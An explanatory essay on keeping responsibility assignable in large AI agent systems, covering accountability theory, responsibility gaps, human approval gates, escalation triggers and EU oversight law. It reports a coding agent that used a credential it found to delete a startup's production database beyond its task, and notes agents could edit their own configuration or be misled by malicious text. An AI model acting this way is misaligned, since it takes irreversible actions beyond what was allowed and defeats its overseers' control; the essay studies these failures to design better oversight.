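# Keeping responsibility assignable in large-scale AI systems

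## What it means for responsibility to be assignable

Responsibility in an AI system is assignable when every decision in building or running the system has a responsible party, meaning a person or body that had authority over the decision and must answer for it. There must also be a route from any problem to someone who can stop it. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV made this a demand of Catholic teaching. His encyclical (a formal papal letter) *Magnifica Humanitas* calls for a clear definition of responsibility "at every stage", from the people who design AI systems to the people who use them. Few would dispute this demand, but it is much harder to say what a system must contain to meet it, because many teams and firms build and run the large systems and some of the work now passes between agents. Agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often over many steps.

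In a hypothetical case, a company runs 1,000 agents that repair its cloud configuration, the settings that determine which servers run, what they store and who can reach them. The company is the deployer, the firm that puts the model behind the agents to use, and it bought access to that model from a provider, the firm that supplies it. At 3 a.m. one agent passes a task to a second, and the second deletes a customer's database. Who is accountable for the deletion, and who should have been called? These may well be different people.

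### Four senses of one word

People use "responsible" in at least four senses, all of which could apply in the database case. An engineer may be responsible for the agents because the company has assigned her the task of looking after them. The head of infrastructure may be responsible in the sense of accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences, because he will have to explain the deletion to the customer and the board. The company may be responsible in the sense of liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm that can apply even to a party that made no mistake, because it owes the customer money. Somebody may also deserve moral blame. One party could be responsible in all four senses, or different parties could be, and possibly nobody deserves blame.

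The senses of responsibility are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that debates about who must pay overlook much of what makes responsibility a useful idea, including the duty to answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the senses differently and treated causation as a separate one. Causation is easy to establish here because the second agent's command deleted the data, but the customer can't tell from that who has to explain the deletion.

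Blame has the strictest conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require that the person had an adequate degree of control over the action and that she knew enough about what she was doing and its consequences. They usually treat each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient. Suppose the engineer gave the agents permission to delete storage some months ago. She controlled the permission but not the deletion, which she didn't hear about until breakfast. Whether she deserves blame then depends on the vaguer question of whether she should have foreseen that such a broad permission would end badly. The answer depends on what the provider had told her and what had gone wrong before. Computing also makes it harder to trace what caused a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy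 gives the example of a plane crash, where the search for a cause usually leads in many directions because such accidents seldom come from a single error.

An organisation can decide in advance who has a task and who will answer for it, and contracts and statutes can settle much of the liability. Who deserves blame depends on what people knew and could do when something went wrong, so it can't be decided in advance. The organisation can change those facts, though, by making sure that the person it names also has the information and the power to intervene.

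### Answering to someone

The duty to answer is the meaning of responsibility that design can affect most, and its standard definition comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition is not specific to them.

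If the cloud company published a frank account of the deletion on its website, Bovens would call that transparency. It may help a forum, but it isn't accountability, because no particular body has to examine the account and nothing has to follow from it. A contract that lets the customer question the company's engineers and then withhold payment would count as accountability. So would an ombudsman with no formal power to punish, as long as an adverse finding can lead to consequences such as bad publicity or pressure from a parliament.

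Accountability in this sense also concerns past conduct. Bovens separates it from control, which includes the orders, incentives and rules that steer conduct beforehand, though he grants that the distinction is thin in practice, since people who expect to face questions adjust what they do. An off switch is a form of control. So is an escalation path, the agreed route by which a problem reaches someone with authority to act, with triggers, time limits and the names of the people to call. A company can have control without accountability if it keeps an excellent on-call rota but never makes anyone justify what they did, and it can have accountability without control if a director answers in full the next morning for an event that no one could have interrupted.

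The second agent cannot itself be the actor unless some person or firm answers for it. It can explain the deletion fluently on request, but it has no money, job or reputation to lose, so it does not meet the last element of the definition on its own. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which works through case studies of agents in use, reports that in practice agents do not reliably behave as if they had to answer to their owner, even though the people around them, and often the agents themselves, treat the owner as the responsible party.

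Usually several forums want an answer at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The customer will ask whether the company kept its contract, a data-protection regulator will ask whether it lost personal data, and an auditor will ask whether it followed its own procedures. They want different information and apply different standards, so an answer that satisfies one may count against the company with another.

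### Many hands and the responsibility gap

A forum looking at a large organisation from outside often cannot work out who contributed what to a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, a name he takes from Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. An organisation's conduct comes out of "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because many people handle each policy, and committee members add rules of their own and leave before anyone puts those rules into practice.

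Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of many hands to computing in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that injured and killed patients with overdoses in the 1980s (retold for students in Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25*). Groups of designers, engineers and programmers build such software, so no one person's work stands out as the cause of the harm. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as unavoidable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and firms owning software without being liable for what it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, returned to the list for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). The list still applies to explanations like "The model made a mistake" for the missing database, which blames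 the computer and treats the error as unavoidable.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the organisation responsible as a single body. It can hold the person at the top responsible and leave the rest to the chain of command. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, or it can judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens finds picking any member hard to defend outside small bodies such as cabinets. He gives the example of fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where a director who ordered secret accounts, a finance head who condoned them and a statistician who only processed data plainly do not deserve the same blame. He thinks judging people by their contribution is fairest, but it also requires the most evidence, because somebody has to establish what each person did.

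A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and no one had the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. It differs from the problem of many hands, in which people may be at fault but hard to identify, so better records help. In a responsibility gap, even perfect records would show that no one involved did wrong. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He reasoned that manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) retells the argument as a choice between banning the machine and accepting actions for which no one is responsible. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. If a weapon that selects its own targets kills civilians, on this argument neither the engineers, who could not have foreseen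 its choice, nor the commander, who did not make that choice, can fairly be blamed.

How much this argument proves depends on its premise, which later papers report differently. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reports Matthias as claiming that prediction is impossible in principle, while *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports only that nobody can *fully* predict the machine. The weaker version is surely true of the cloud company's agents, but it does not establish a responsibility gap, because people rarely foresee the exact harm they cause. A manager who gives a new employee the power to erase any customer's data on the first day cannot say what will go wrong, but he can see that something might, and that is normally enough for some blame. Similarly, the danger of letting agents delete things unchecked was foreseeable, even if the deletion at 3 a.m.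 was not.

Philosophers have since divided the gap into kinds and disputed whether it is always bad. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A company might close the gap in public accountability by submitting to an outside body's questions, yet leave the gap in culpability open. John Danaher has argued that a gap can be welcome when it relieves people of a tragic choice, a defence that fits the rationing of ventilators better than the loss of a database. *Consent Chain Degradation* is about robots, but its parallel idea of a *consent gap* is closer to the cloud company's position. A consent gap exists when no identifiable consent, from a person or by delegation, authorises the specific thing the machine does. Nobody at the company authorised this deletion, though several people authorised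 something close to it.

### Where someone decides

If an unforeseeable action traces back to foreseeable choices, it matters where the choices fall. "At every stage" has to cover at least these:

1. Starting a training run. The provider commits data and computing power to making a model, and someone there has the authority to begin, pause or abandon the run.
2. Evaluation. Someone chooses the tests, decides who runs them, and settles what result would hold the model back.
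3. Release. Someone decides who gets the model, with which safeguards and with what warnings.
4. Integration by a deployer. The deployer connects the model to its own tools and data and sets permissions. The cloud company's agents acquired the power to delete a database here.
5. An agent's action in operation. The software makes the immediate choice. The human decision lies in the arrangement around it: an action may wait until a person approves it (a human in the loop), or the system may act while a person watches and can intervene (a human on the loop), or neither.
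6. Response to an incident. Someone decides whether to suspend the agents, what to restore, when to tell the customer, and what to change afterwards.

Training, evaluation and release normally have managers, with job titles and minutes of meetings. Operation is the exception, and it is also the stage where scale has changed the problem most. Bureaucracies have divided work among many people for centuries, and trading programs have long acted faster than people can follow, but it is new for very many agents to work at machine speed across several firms.

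Among 1,000 agents there are 999,000 possible handovers from one agent to another, counting direction, and nobody draws up a reporting line for each. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the chain of command in human organisations eases the problem of many hands by determining who bears ultimate responsibility, and systems of many agents have no equivalent. The orchestrator, which hands out the tasks, has nominal authority but sees little of how the other agents reason, while the agent doing the work controls the operation but lacks the wider context. So the second agent at 3 a.m. may have been unable to tell that a customer depended on the database. This argument is based on the structure of such systems, not on measurements, and it holds only inside the agent system, since a person switched the orchestrator on.

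Speed removes the pauses in which people used to catch mistakes. The policies Bovens describes passed from desk to desk over months, and someone at each desk had a chance to object. In an AI system, a handover and a deletion can both finish before an engineer has time to look at them.

Different companies may own different links in a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which a task and its permissions pass. In the typical chain described by *Auditable Agents* (2026), a task passes from a user to an agent, then to a skill (a packaged add-on), a tool and an outside service, perhaps with a human approval on the way. In the paper's example, which resembles the database case, agent A delegates a task to agent B, B uses a third party's skill to call an external service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not A's part in starting the task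 or how the skill came to be involved. *Auditable Agents* proposes to measure this kind of loss as *attribution completeness*, the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. A log that recorded only the last caller would score zero on delegated actions. Official work on the problem is recent. *Agents of Chaos* cites an initiative that NIST, the American standards institute, announced in February 2026, whose priorities include the identity and authorisation of agents.

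### How far the research has got

The broadest survey of what organisations can do to keep responsibility assignable is *LAAF* (Layered Accountability Architecture Framework), by Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (August 2026). They searched five databases for work on accountability in applications of large language models, the text-generating systems on which most current agents run. The search returned 4,512 records, or 3,825 without duplicates. Screening titles, abstracts, introductions and then full texts left 122 studies, which they analysed alongside 12 laws and standards. They rated 28 of the studies high on quality, 71 medium, and 23 as conceptual work without validation.

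Chaturvedi and colleagues sort the field into four layers by distance from the model and illustrate them with a clinician's request for a summary of a patient's options for anticoagulation (treatment to prevent blood clots). At layer 1, provenance, the record identifies the model, its version and what the provider has disclosed about its risks. At layer 2, application logic, the software bases the answer on retrieved clinical guidelines, attaches a citation to each claim and a score for uncertainty, and abstains on a contraindication where confidence is low. At layer 3, human oversight, a named clinician overrides one unsupported sentence and records the reason. At layer 4, governance and redress, the organisation logs the override, a later audit of repeated abstentions leads to a documented configuration change, and a patient who was harmed has a way to seek redress. The example is invented,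 and they do not claim that the framework works in practice.

The reviewers mainly find that mechanisms become less mature the further they are from the model, while legal duties become more specific. Retrieval and logging are standard in production. Human review has been tested mostly under simulated conditions, and a governance committee may meet without any record that it has ever changed a deployment. The reviewers describe a steady decline in maturity, but their own ratings don't support one. They rate layers 3 and 4 both as medium, and they rate watermarking, a layer 1 technique that embeds a detectable signal in generated text, as only emerging. A weaker claim still holds, that there is little evidence for the mechanisms that involve people and institutions. Enforcement and redress received the least attention of any aspect of accountability in the 122 studies.

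The legal half of the review's finding gives 2 August 2026 as the date the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start to apply. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

The larger limit for the cloud company, which Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge, is that their framework assumes a person reviews a single output before anyone acts on it. An agent's action may finish before any point of review exists. To cover agents, they suggest, records would have to attach to actions instead of text, oversight would have to become advance permission with a budget of actions, and governance would need the means to interrupt agents and roll back what they did. They leave this extension to future research. They also observe that a deployer cannot give orders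 to its provider, but can choose another model, negotiate a contract or rely on the regulator. They believe accountability most often breaks down between deployer and provider, though they give no count of cases.

They waver on who should ultimately be accountable. They want every override, configuration change and sign-off to be traceable to a named individual, but at layer 4, where they expect accountability to be resolved after harm has occurred, they list the deploying organisation, as a corporate entity, as the accountable actor.

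Anyone who investigated the deletion would face the same choice among several candidates. The provider released a model that would issue such a command. One engineer granted the permission to delete, another set up the handover between agents, and a manager agreed to run them through the night. Each can truthfully name someone else who contributed. Choosing whom to call at 3 a.m. is a separate decision, since that person must be reachable and have the power to suspend the agents, but need not be the one who deals with the customer in the morning. Proposals for organising such systems variously place responsibility with a human approver, with a named owner under institutional checks, in a signed record of delegation, or with the organisation as a whole.

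## A person who approves each consequential action

The most direct way to make a person answerable for a deletion is to have a person decide beforehand whether to allow it. On this view, only a person can answer for a decision, so the agent only proposes actions. An engineer who reads and approves a request to delete a customer's database would then have the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide rules on agents, similarly separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it.

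Another argument for human approval is that people know things the software cannot find out. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that an instruction like "fix this bug" is too vague for a second model to check the agent's actions against, and leaves out some of what matters, such as boundaries the user never thought to mention. The malicious text that misleads an agent can also mislead the model judging it. Of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems that Wang, Li and Tian examined as of April 2026, 15 asked a person for approval while the agent ran, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

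This agreement among vendors is weaker evidence than the large-scale validation Wang and colleagues take it to be, since a vendor might also add approval prompts because they are easy to build or because they move the blame to the user. Wang and colleagues also report that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. Few people therefore defend requiring approval for every action, and much of the design work goes into deciding which actions are consequential enough to require it.

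### What counts as control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account of what the approver is supposed to provide. Campaigners and governments were demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

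Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if either were different. An image classifier failed this condition when it told wolves from huskies correctly but relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that deletes any storage labelled "unused" may have the same defect. It gives good results while the labels are correct, but if somebody mislabels a volume that a customer depends on, the agent will delete it.

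Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they will answer for it but overestimate the weapon. There is a responsibility gap because no one person has both kinds of understanding, even though the group does. The cloud company would have the same gap if its engineer knew that the agents misread labels but its manager, who had signed for them, did not.

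An approver can help with both conditions. She can refuse for a reason that the agent failed to track, and she knows that the decision is hers. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being in the loop is enough, since a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on has too little information to control anything. They also deny that control has to be direct or close in time to the action. Some critics of autonomous weapons argued that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda replied that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's general point, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they need.

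So the theory does not by itself require a person to approve each action. An engineer who set narrow permissions, understood the agents and accepted that she would answer for them could satisfy the tracing condition even if nobody approved individual actions. The case for requiring approval is strongest when nobody is confident that the agents generally track the right reasons, because a person can at least check the particular action.

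### Inside an approval gate

Suppose the second agent at the cloud company is about to delete the database, but the company requires approval first. The agent produces a proposal, and the surrounding software suspends the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies that the software registers the request with a higher authority, notifies that authority and resumes the agent only after a response. That authority may be a person or another agent with more permissions, and the second option would not satisfy anyone who holds that only people can answer for decisions. The proposal needs to identify the exact action and its target, because approval to "clean up storage" would cover almost anything.

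The reviewer then needs evidence. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends a short request that makes the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score, instead of long logs or raw data. It reports that Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language and mentions side effects. For a command that backs up a database, for example, the explanation adds that the original will not change. A request to "delete volume 7f3a" would be accurate but nearly useless to an engineer who didn't know what was on the volume. She would need to see that it holds live customer data, when someone last used it, and whether a backup exists.

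The reviewer's options are usually to approve or reject, but IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a complex plan before the agent carries it out, and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. The request also needs a time limit. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, approval lets execution continue, rejection terminates it, and a time-out either terminates it or keeps it on hold, depending on the organisation's configuration. IMDA recommends refusal by default when no supervisor can be reached. That is the right default for deleting a database, which can still be done later, but it would be a poor one for a request to disconnect a server that is leaking personal data, because the leak would continue. The company therefore has to choose the time-out rule for each action separately.

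Finally, the software records what happened. One design, described below, logs each change in a review's state, from suspension through assignment to approval, rejection or time-out. The record should also include what the reviewer saw. Otherwise, nobody can later establish whether she knew what she was approving.

### Watching instead of approving

A human on the loop supervises an AI agent but does not approve its actions in advance. If the agent tries to delete a database while the engineer supervising it is asleep, the deletion goes ahead. An approval gate would block the deletion until she approved it.

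Most real arrangements mix the two. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around models, describes systems where a person approves an action beforehand, systems where a person inspects the results afterwards, and systems that run autonomously but halt when particular risk signals appear. IMDA sets out a range from a person who approves every action to a person who only observes, possibly by auditing afterwards. In its second most autonomous arrangement, the agent asks a person only when it fails or reaches a critical step, such as deleting a database.

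Watching an agent works when errors develop slowly or someone can undo them, but it offers little protection against a fast, irreversible command. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that a person in or on the loop may be ineffective when the system operates at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. Approval gates have the same problem if requests arrive faster than people can read them, but a gate can at least make the agent wait.

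### Deciding what to escalate

The simplest trigger for approval is a fixed list of actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which coding agents help scientists run computations, lets agents read logs and documentation freely and edit files inside the user's own project directories. In its approval mode, a person must confirm every submission of a computing job and every write elsewhere in the user's home directory. Without the second rule, an agent could edit its own configuration and so change its own permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts such lists in order. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow it, and anything left over goes to a person. A new kind of action therefore goes to a person unless the rules that allow actions are too broad. Designers sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they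 could do.

Other triggers depend on the circumstances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several in one formula. An agent escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the action's cost exceeds a limit. Any one of these is enough, which matters because an agent can be confident and wrong. With a threshold of 95%, an agent that put its chance of success at 99% would be allowed to delete the database if confidence were the only test.

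In learned deferral, developers train a model on past cases to predict when a person would do better than the software. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) instead tests how well a model applies a written policy to an agent that is about to act. The model can let the agent continue, show progress, ask for clarification, request approval or escalate, and it also chooses what evidence to show, such as risk flags or a timeline. The same instructions in all 15,900 trials told the model to ask a person only when an action is materially risky, for instance because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse. A model can weigh context that a fixed list ignores, but people cannot read its decision rule as they can read a list, and Wang and colleagues' concern about misleading text also applies to it.

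Underneath all of these is a question about cost, which a little arithmetic makes explicit. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Without review the expected loss is p × L. With review it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus c. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose that 1% of actions are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and a review costs $5. If an error would cost $50,000, each review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $300, so the company should review. If an error would cost $100, each review prevents an average loss of only $0.60, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even when an error would cost about $833. Even a reviewer who caught only 10% of errors would prevent an average loss of $50 per review when an error would cost $50,000.

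The numbers are invented, and p and d are hard to estimate in practice. The share of errors caught may also fall as requests pile up, and the rule omits the cost of delay and of rejecting good actions unless the company adds them to c. The rule still shows why a confidence threshold is a poor trigger by itself, since the threshold accounts for p but not L. But the rule only identifies where review saves money. Someone must still answer for the $100 error that no one reviewed, most naturally whoever decided that such actions could go ahead.

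### A system that chooses its own reviews

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes an architecture called Cognitive Core for decisions such as loan changes and insurance appeals. Seck wants a system that cannot carry out certain decisions until a person has signed off, rather than one whose outputs people can override. The software divides a decision into nine kinds of step, including retrieving evidence, checking it against rules, reaching a conclusion and then challenging that conclusion. A final step assigns the case to one of four tiers. Decisions in the "auto" and "spot check" tiers take effect, but those in "spot check" also enter a queue from which people sample 10%. The software suspends decisions in the "gate" and "hold" tiers for a person to review.

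The choice of tier rests on several signals rather than a single confidence score from the model. The software calculates some of them, such as how many of the specified sources returned data, how many of the applicable rules the system checked, and how often it cited evidence. The model also reports how sound its reasoning was and how clearly the evidence supports the result, and these self-assessments carry 40% of the weight. The software also checks for inconsistencies between steps, and if it finds a critical one, it marks the conclusion as unwarranted whatever the score. The final step uses all this and the outcome of the challenge. It can raise a case above the default tier but never lower it, and its choice is then locked. However, a language model performs this step, and the reference implementation uses a less capable model for it than for the challenge.

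Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against American health insurers that had refused to authorise treatment. The correct answer could be to overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn part of it, or send it back because of a procedural defect. For comparison, Seck gave the same material to two simpler systems built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One, based on a method called ReAct, decided in a single call to the model. The other, based on Plan-and-Solve, wrote a plan in one call and followed it in another. Both tended to overturn refusals they should have upheld, sometimes after correctly finding that the criteria were not met.

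One of the harder appeals concerned surgery at two levels of the neck, only one of which met the insurer's criteria. Cognitive Core first gave the right answer, which was to overturn the refusal in part. After its own challenge step raised an objection, it wrongly switched to overturning the whole refusal. A second challenge did not settle the matter either, so the system sent the case to a person. The first challenge had made the answer worse, but the unresolved disagreement was a good reason to escalate.

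Seck reports 10 correct answers out of 11 for Cognitive Core, 6 for ReAct and 5 for Plan-and-Solve, but Seck's own table of cases marks only 9, 5 and 4 as correct, and Seck's text describes two cases that Cognitive Core got wrong. Seck puts more weight on "silent errors", wrong decisions that would have taken effect with no signal for review, and reports none for Cognitive Core, 5 for ReAct and 6 for Plan-and-Solve (6 and 7 for the last two by the table). Both of Cognitive Core's errors did go to the gate tier.

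That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Cognitive Core sent most cases to a person. According to the table, it sent 7 of the 11, 6 at the gate tier and 1 on hold, although the text counts 5 that avoided mandatory review. A random selection of 7 cases would have included both errors 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10). The simpler systems, as Seck describes them, had no way to ask for review, so all their errors were silent by construction. No human reviewers took part, so the test can't show whether a person would have corrected the two errors or approved them. Seck chose the cases to expose the kinds of failure that the architecture was meant to handle, and acknowledges that 11 cases in one field are too few for confidence in the accuracy figures. The design is a serious attempt to make a system detect when a case needs human review, but the benchmark hardly tests whether it succeeds.

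### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the main European rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, and it requires less prior approval than people sometimes suppose. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them in or identify measures for the deployer to put in place.

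The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

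A human on the loop could satisfy every item on this list. Only the article's fifth paragraph requires confirmation before anyone acts on the system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which explains the rule and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. There is a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

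None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. Whether the cloud company's agents would count as high-risk might depend on whose servers they repair.

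### Which gate would have caught the deletion

The triggers give different results for the database.

| Trigger | Would it have stopped the deletion at 3 a.m.? |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Yes, if the list includes deleting storage by every available route |
| Irreversibility | Yes, unless someone has wrongly classed the deletion as reversible |
| Spending limit | Probably not, because the command itself costs almost nothing |
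| Confidence threshold | Only if the agent was unsure |
| Learned deferral | Perhaps, depending on the cases the model learned from |

Requiring a person's approval at the handover between the two agents might well have failed, because the first agent may have asked for a routine repair without mentioning deletion. The company needs to require approval for the delete command itself, and the system should refuse the command if nobody replies.

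A case from April 2026 shows how much the exact position of the approval step matters. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted the company's production database through its cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jeremy Crane, put much of the blame on Railway, whose programming interface let a single call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation.

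Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the provider's side on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave it access to the whole account, and it deleted the volume as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could undo them, but the API the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data. It says the backups had only appeared to be gone, and it has since applied the same delay to the API.

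A gate on the agent's official list of tools would have missed this deletion, because the agent sent the command straight to the provider, Railway, with a token it had found. A gate on network requests or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) could have caught it. CodeBuddy asks for approval of both by default, but approval of a shell command is permanent for that command or project, so an earlier approval might have let this one through unless CodeBuddy's monitoring found it suspicious. A confirmation step at Railway would have been more dependable, because the deletion had to pass through Railway by any route. The confirmation request would have needed to reach a person through a channel the agent couldn't use, because otherwise the agent could have confirmed its own request.

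The 48-hour delay instead reduces L. When anyone can restore the database with one click, a mistaken deletion does no more harm than the interruption it causes, and the company may reasonably let some deletions proceed and have someone inspect them in the morning. For deletions that remain permanent, an engineer who approves the request at 3 a.m. is responsible for that decision, whether or not she was alert enough to make it well. If no request reaches her because a colleague left one route to deletion off the list, there is no approver to hold responsible, and the company has to find out who was in charge of the list.

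## A named owner for each system, and a second body that checks the owner

Whoever left a deletion route off the list made that mistake once, probably months before an agent used the route. People who want a named owner for each system would govern such earlier decisions instead of approving each action. They argue that the company settled most of what its agents would do when it decided what they could reach, when they must ask and who could switch them off. They want a named person to have authority over those choices and answer for the results, and someone outside that person's team to be able to overrule them.

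If each of the cloud company's 1,000 agents took 50 consequential actions a night, approving them individually would require 50,000 decisions a night. Granting permission to delete storage requires only one decision, which the head of infrastructure can make during the day, after asking the provider how often the model misreads labels. He then controls the permission and has a fair idea of what could go wrong, so he comes closer to meeting the conditions for blame than an engineer with thirty seconds to read a prompt. The owner also answers for errors too minor to be worth a review.

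A named owner must be able to change the system or stop it. Having his name on the form may affect how he acts, but without that power he can only receive complaints. He also can't be the only check on the system. A head of infrastructure who bought agents to cut his repair costs, for example, will find it hard to conclude that they should be stopped.

### Recording who owns what

Companies often record ownership in a responsibility matrix, also called a RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each decision. The labels are confusing, because "responsible" here means only that someone does the work. The person in the "accountable" column has the final say and answers for the decision, so that person is the responsible party and the named owner. The cloud company might fill in two rows like this:

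| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the repair agents delete storage | Platform engineer | Head of infrastructure | Risk officer, data-protection officer, model provider | On-call engineers |
| Suspend the agents at night | On-call engineer | Head of infrastructure | Nobody | Risk officer, affected customers |

Only one name belongs in the "accountable" column, because two people who share the final say can each assume the other has checked. The second row lists "nobody" because an engineer who has to consult a colleague before suspending the agents at 3 a.m. will lose time she needs. The head of infrastructure therefore gives her the authority in advance and is accountable for doing so.

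*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), aimed mainly at clinical research, recommends that organisations draw up the matrix when they set a system's objectives, before design begins. Under the framework, developers later sign off changes to the model, and a quality-assurance or validation lead authorises the validation report after an independent review. Release then requires formal authorisation, including plans for rollback and escalation. The paper outlines this process but does not test whether it works.

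A matrix also covers only the decisions someone thought to list. PocketOS, the startup whose agent deleted a production database with a token it had found, needed an owner for which credentials the agent could reach. A row for which tools the agent could use would not have helped. Being consulted also doesn't allow the risk officer to stop anything. A company that wants her to be able to overrule the head of infrastructure has to give her a veto separately.

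### A check that fails on different cases

Banks usually organise that second check as three lines of defence: the business that runs a system, a separate risk or compliance function, and internal audit. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) applies this arrangement to agents in finance. The business owns the agents, their permissions and what happens to customers. The risk function sets risk policy, challenges the business's measurements and oversees any move to restrict an agent. Internal audit tests whether the controls are well designed and effective, but doesn't operate them. The board and senior management remain accountable for how much risk the bank accepts.

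At the cloud company, the risk officer would report to someone other than the head of infrastructure and could withdraw the permission to delete. An auditor would later sample the permissions to check whether the risk officer had really examined them.

Separation of duties applies the same idea to single changes, so that no one person can complete a risky change alone. The engineer who drafts a permission can't approve it, and neither she nor the approver can edit the log. The rule applies equally to software accounts. PocketOS's agent held one token that let it both order and complete the deletion.

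What a second check is worth depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Suppose the head of infrastructure fails to notice 30% of dangerous permissions, and so does the risk officer. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 30%, and the company has paid for two reviews and received one. When each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

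m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, that comes to 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%, so the correlation halves the benefit of the second check. A risk officer who looks for what engineers tend to overlook could get the figure below 9%.

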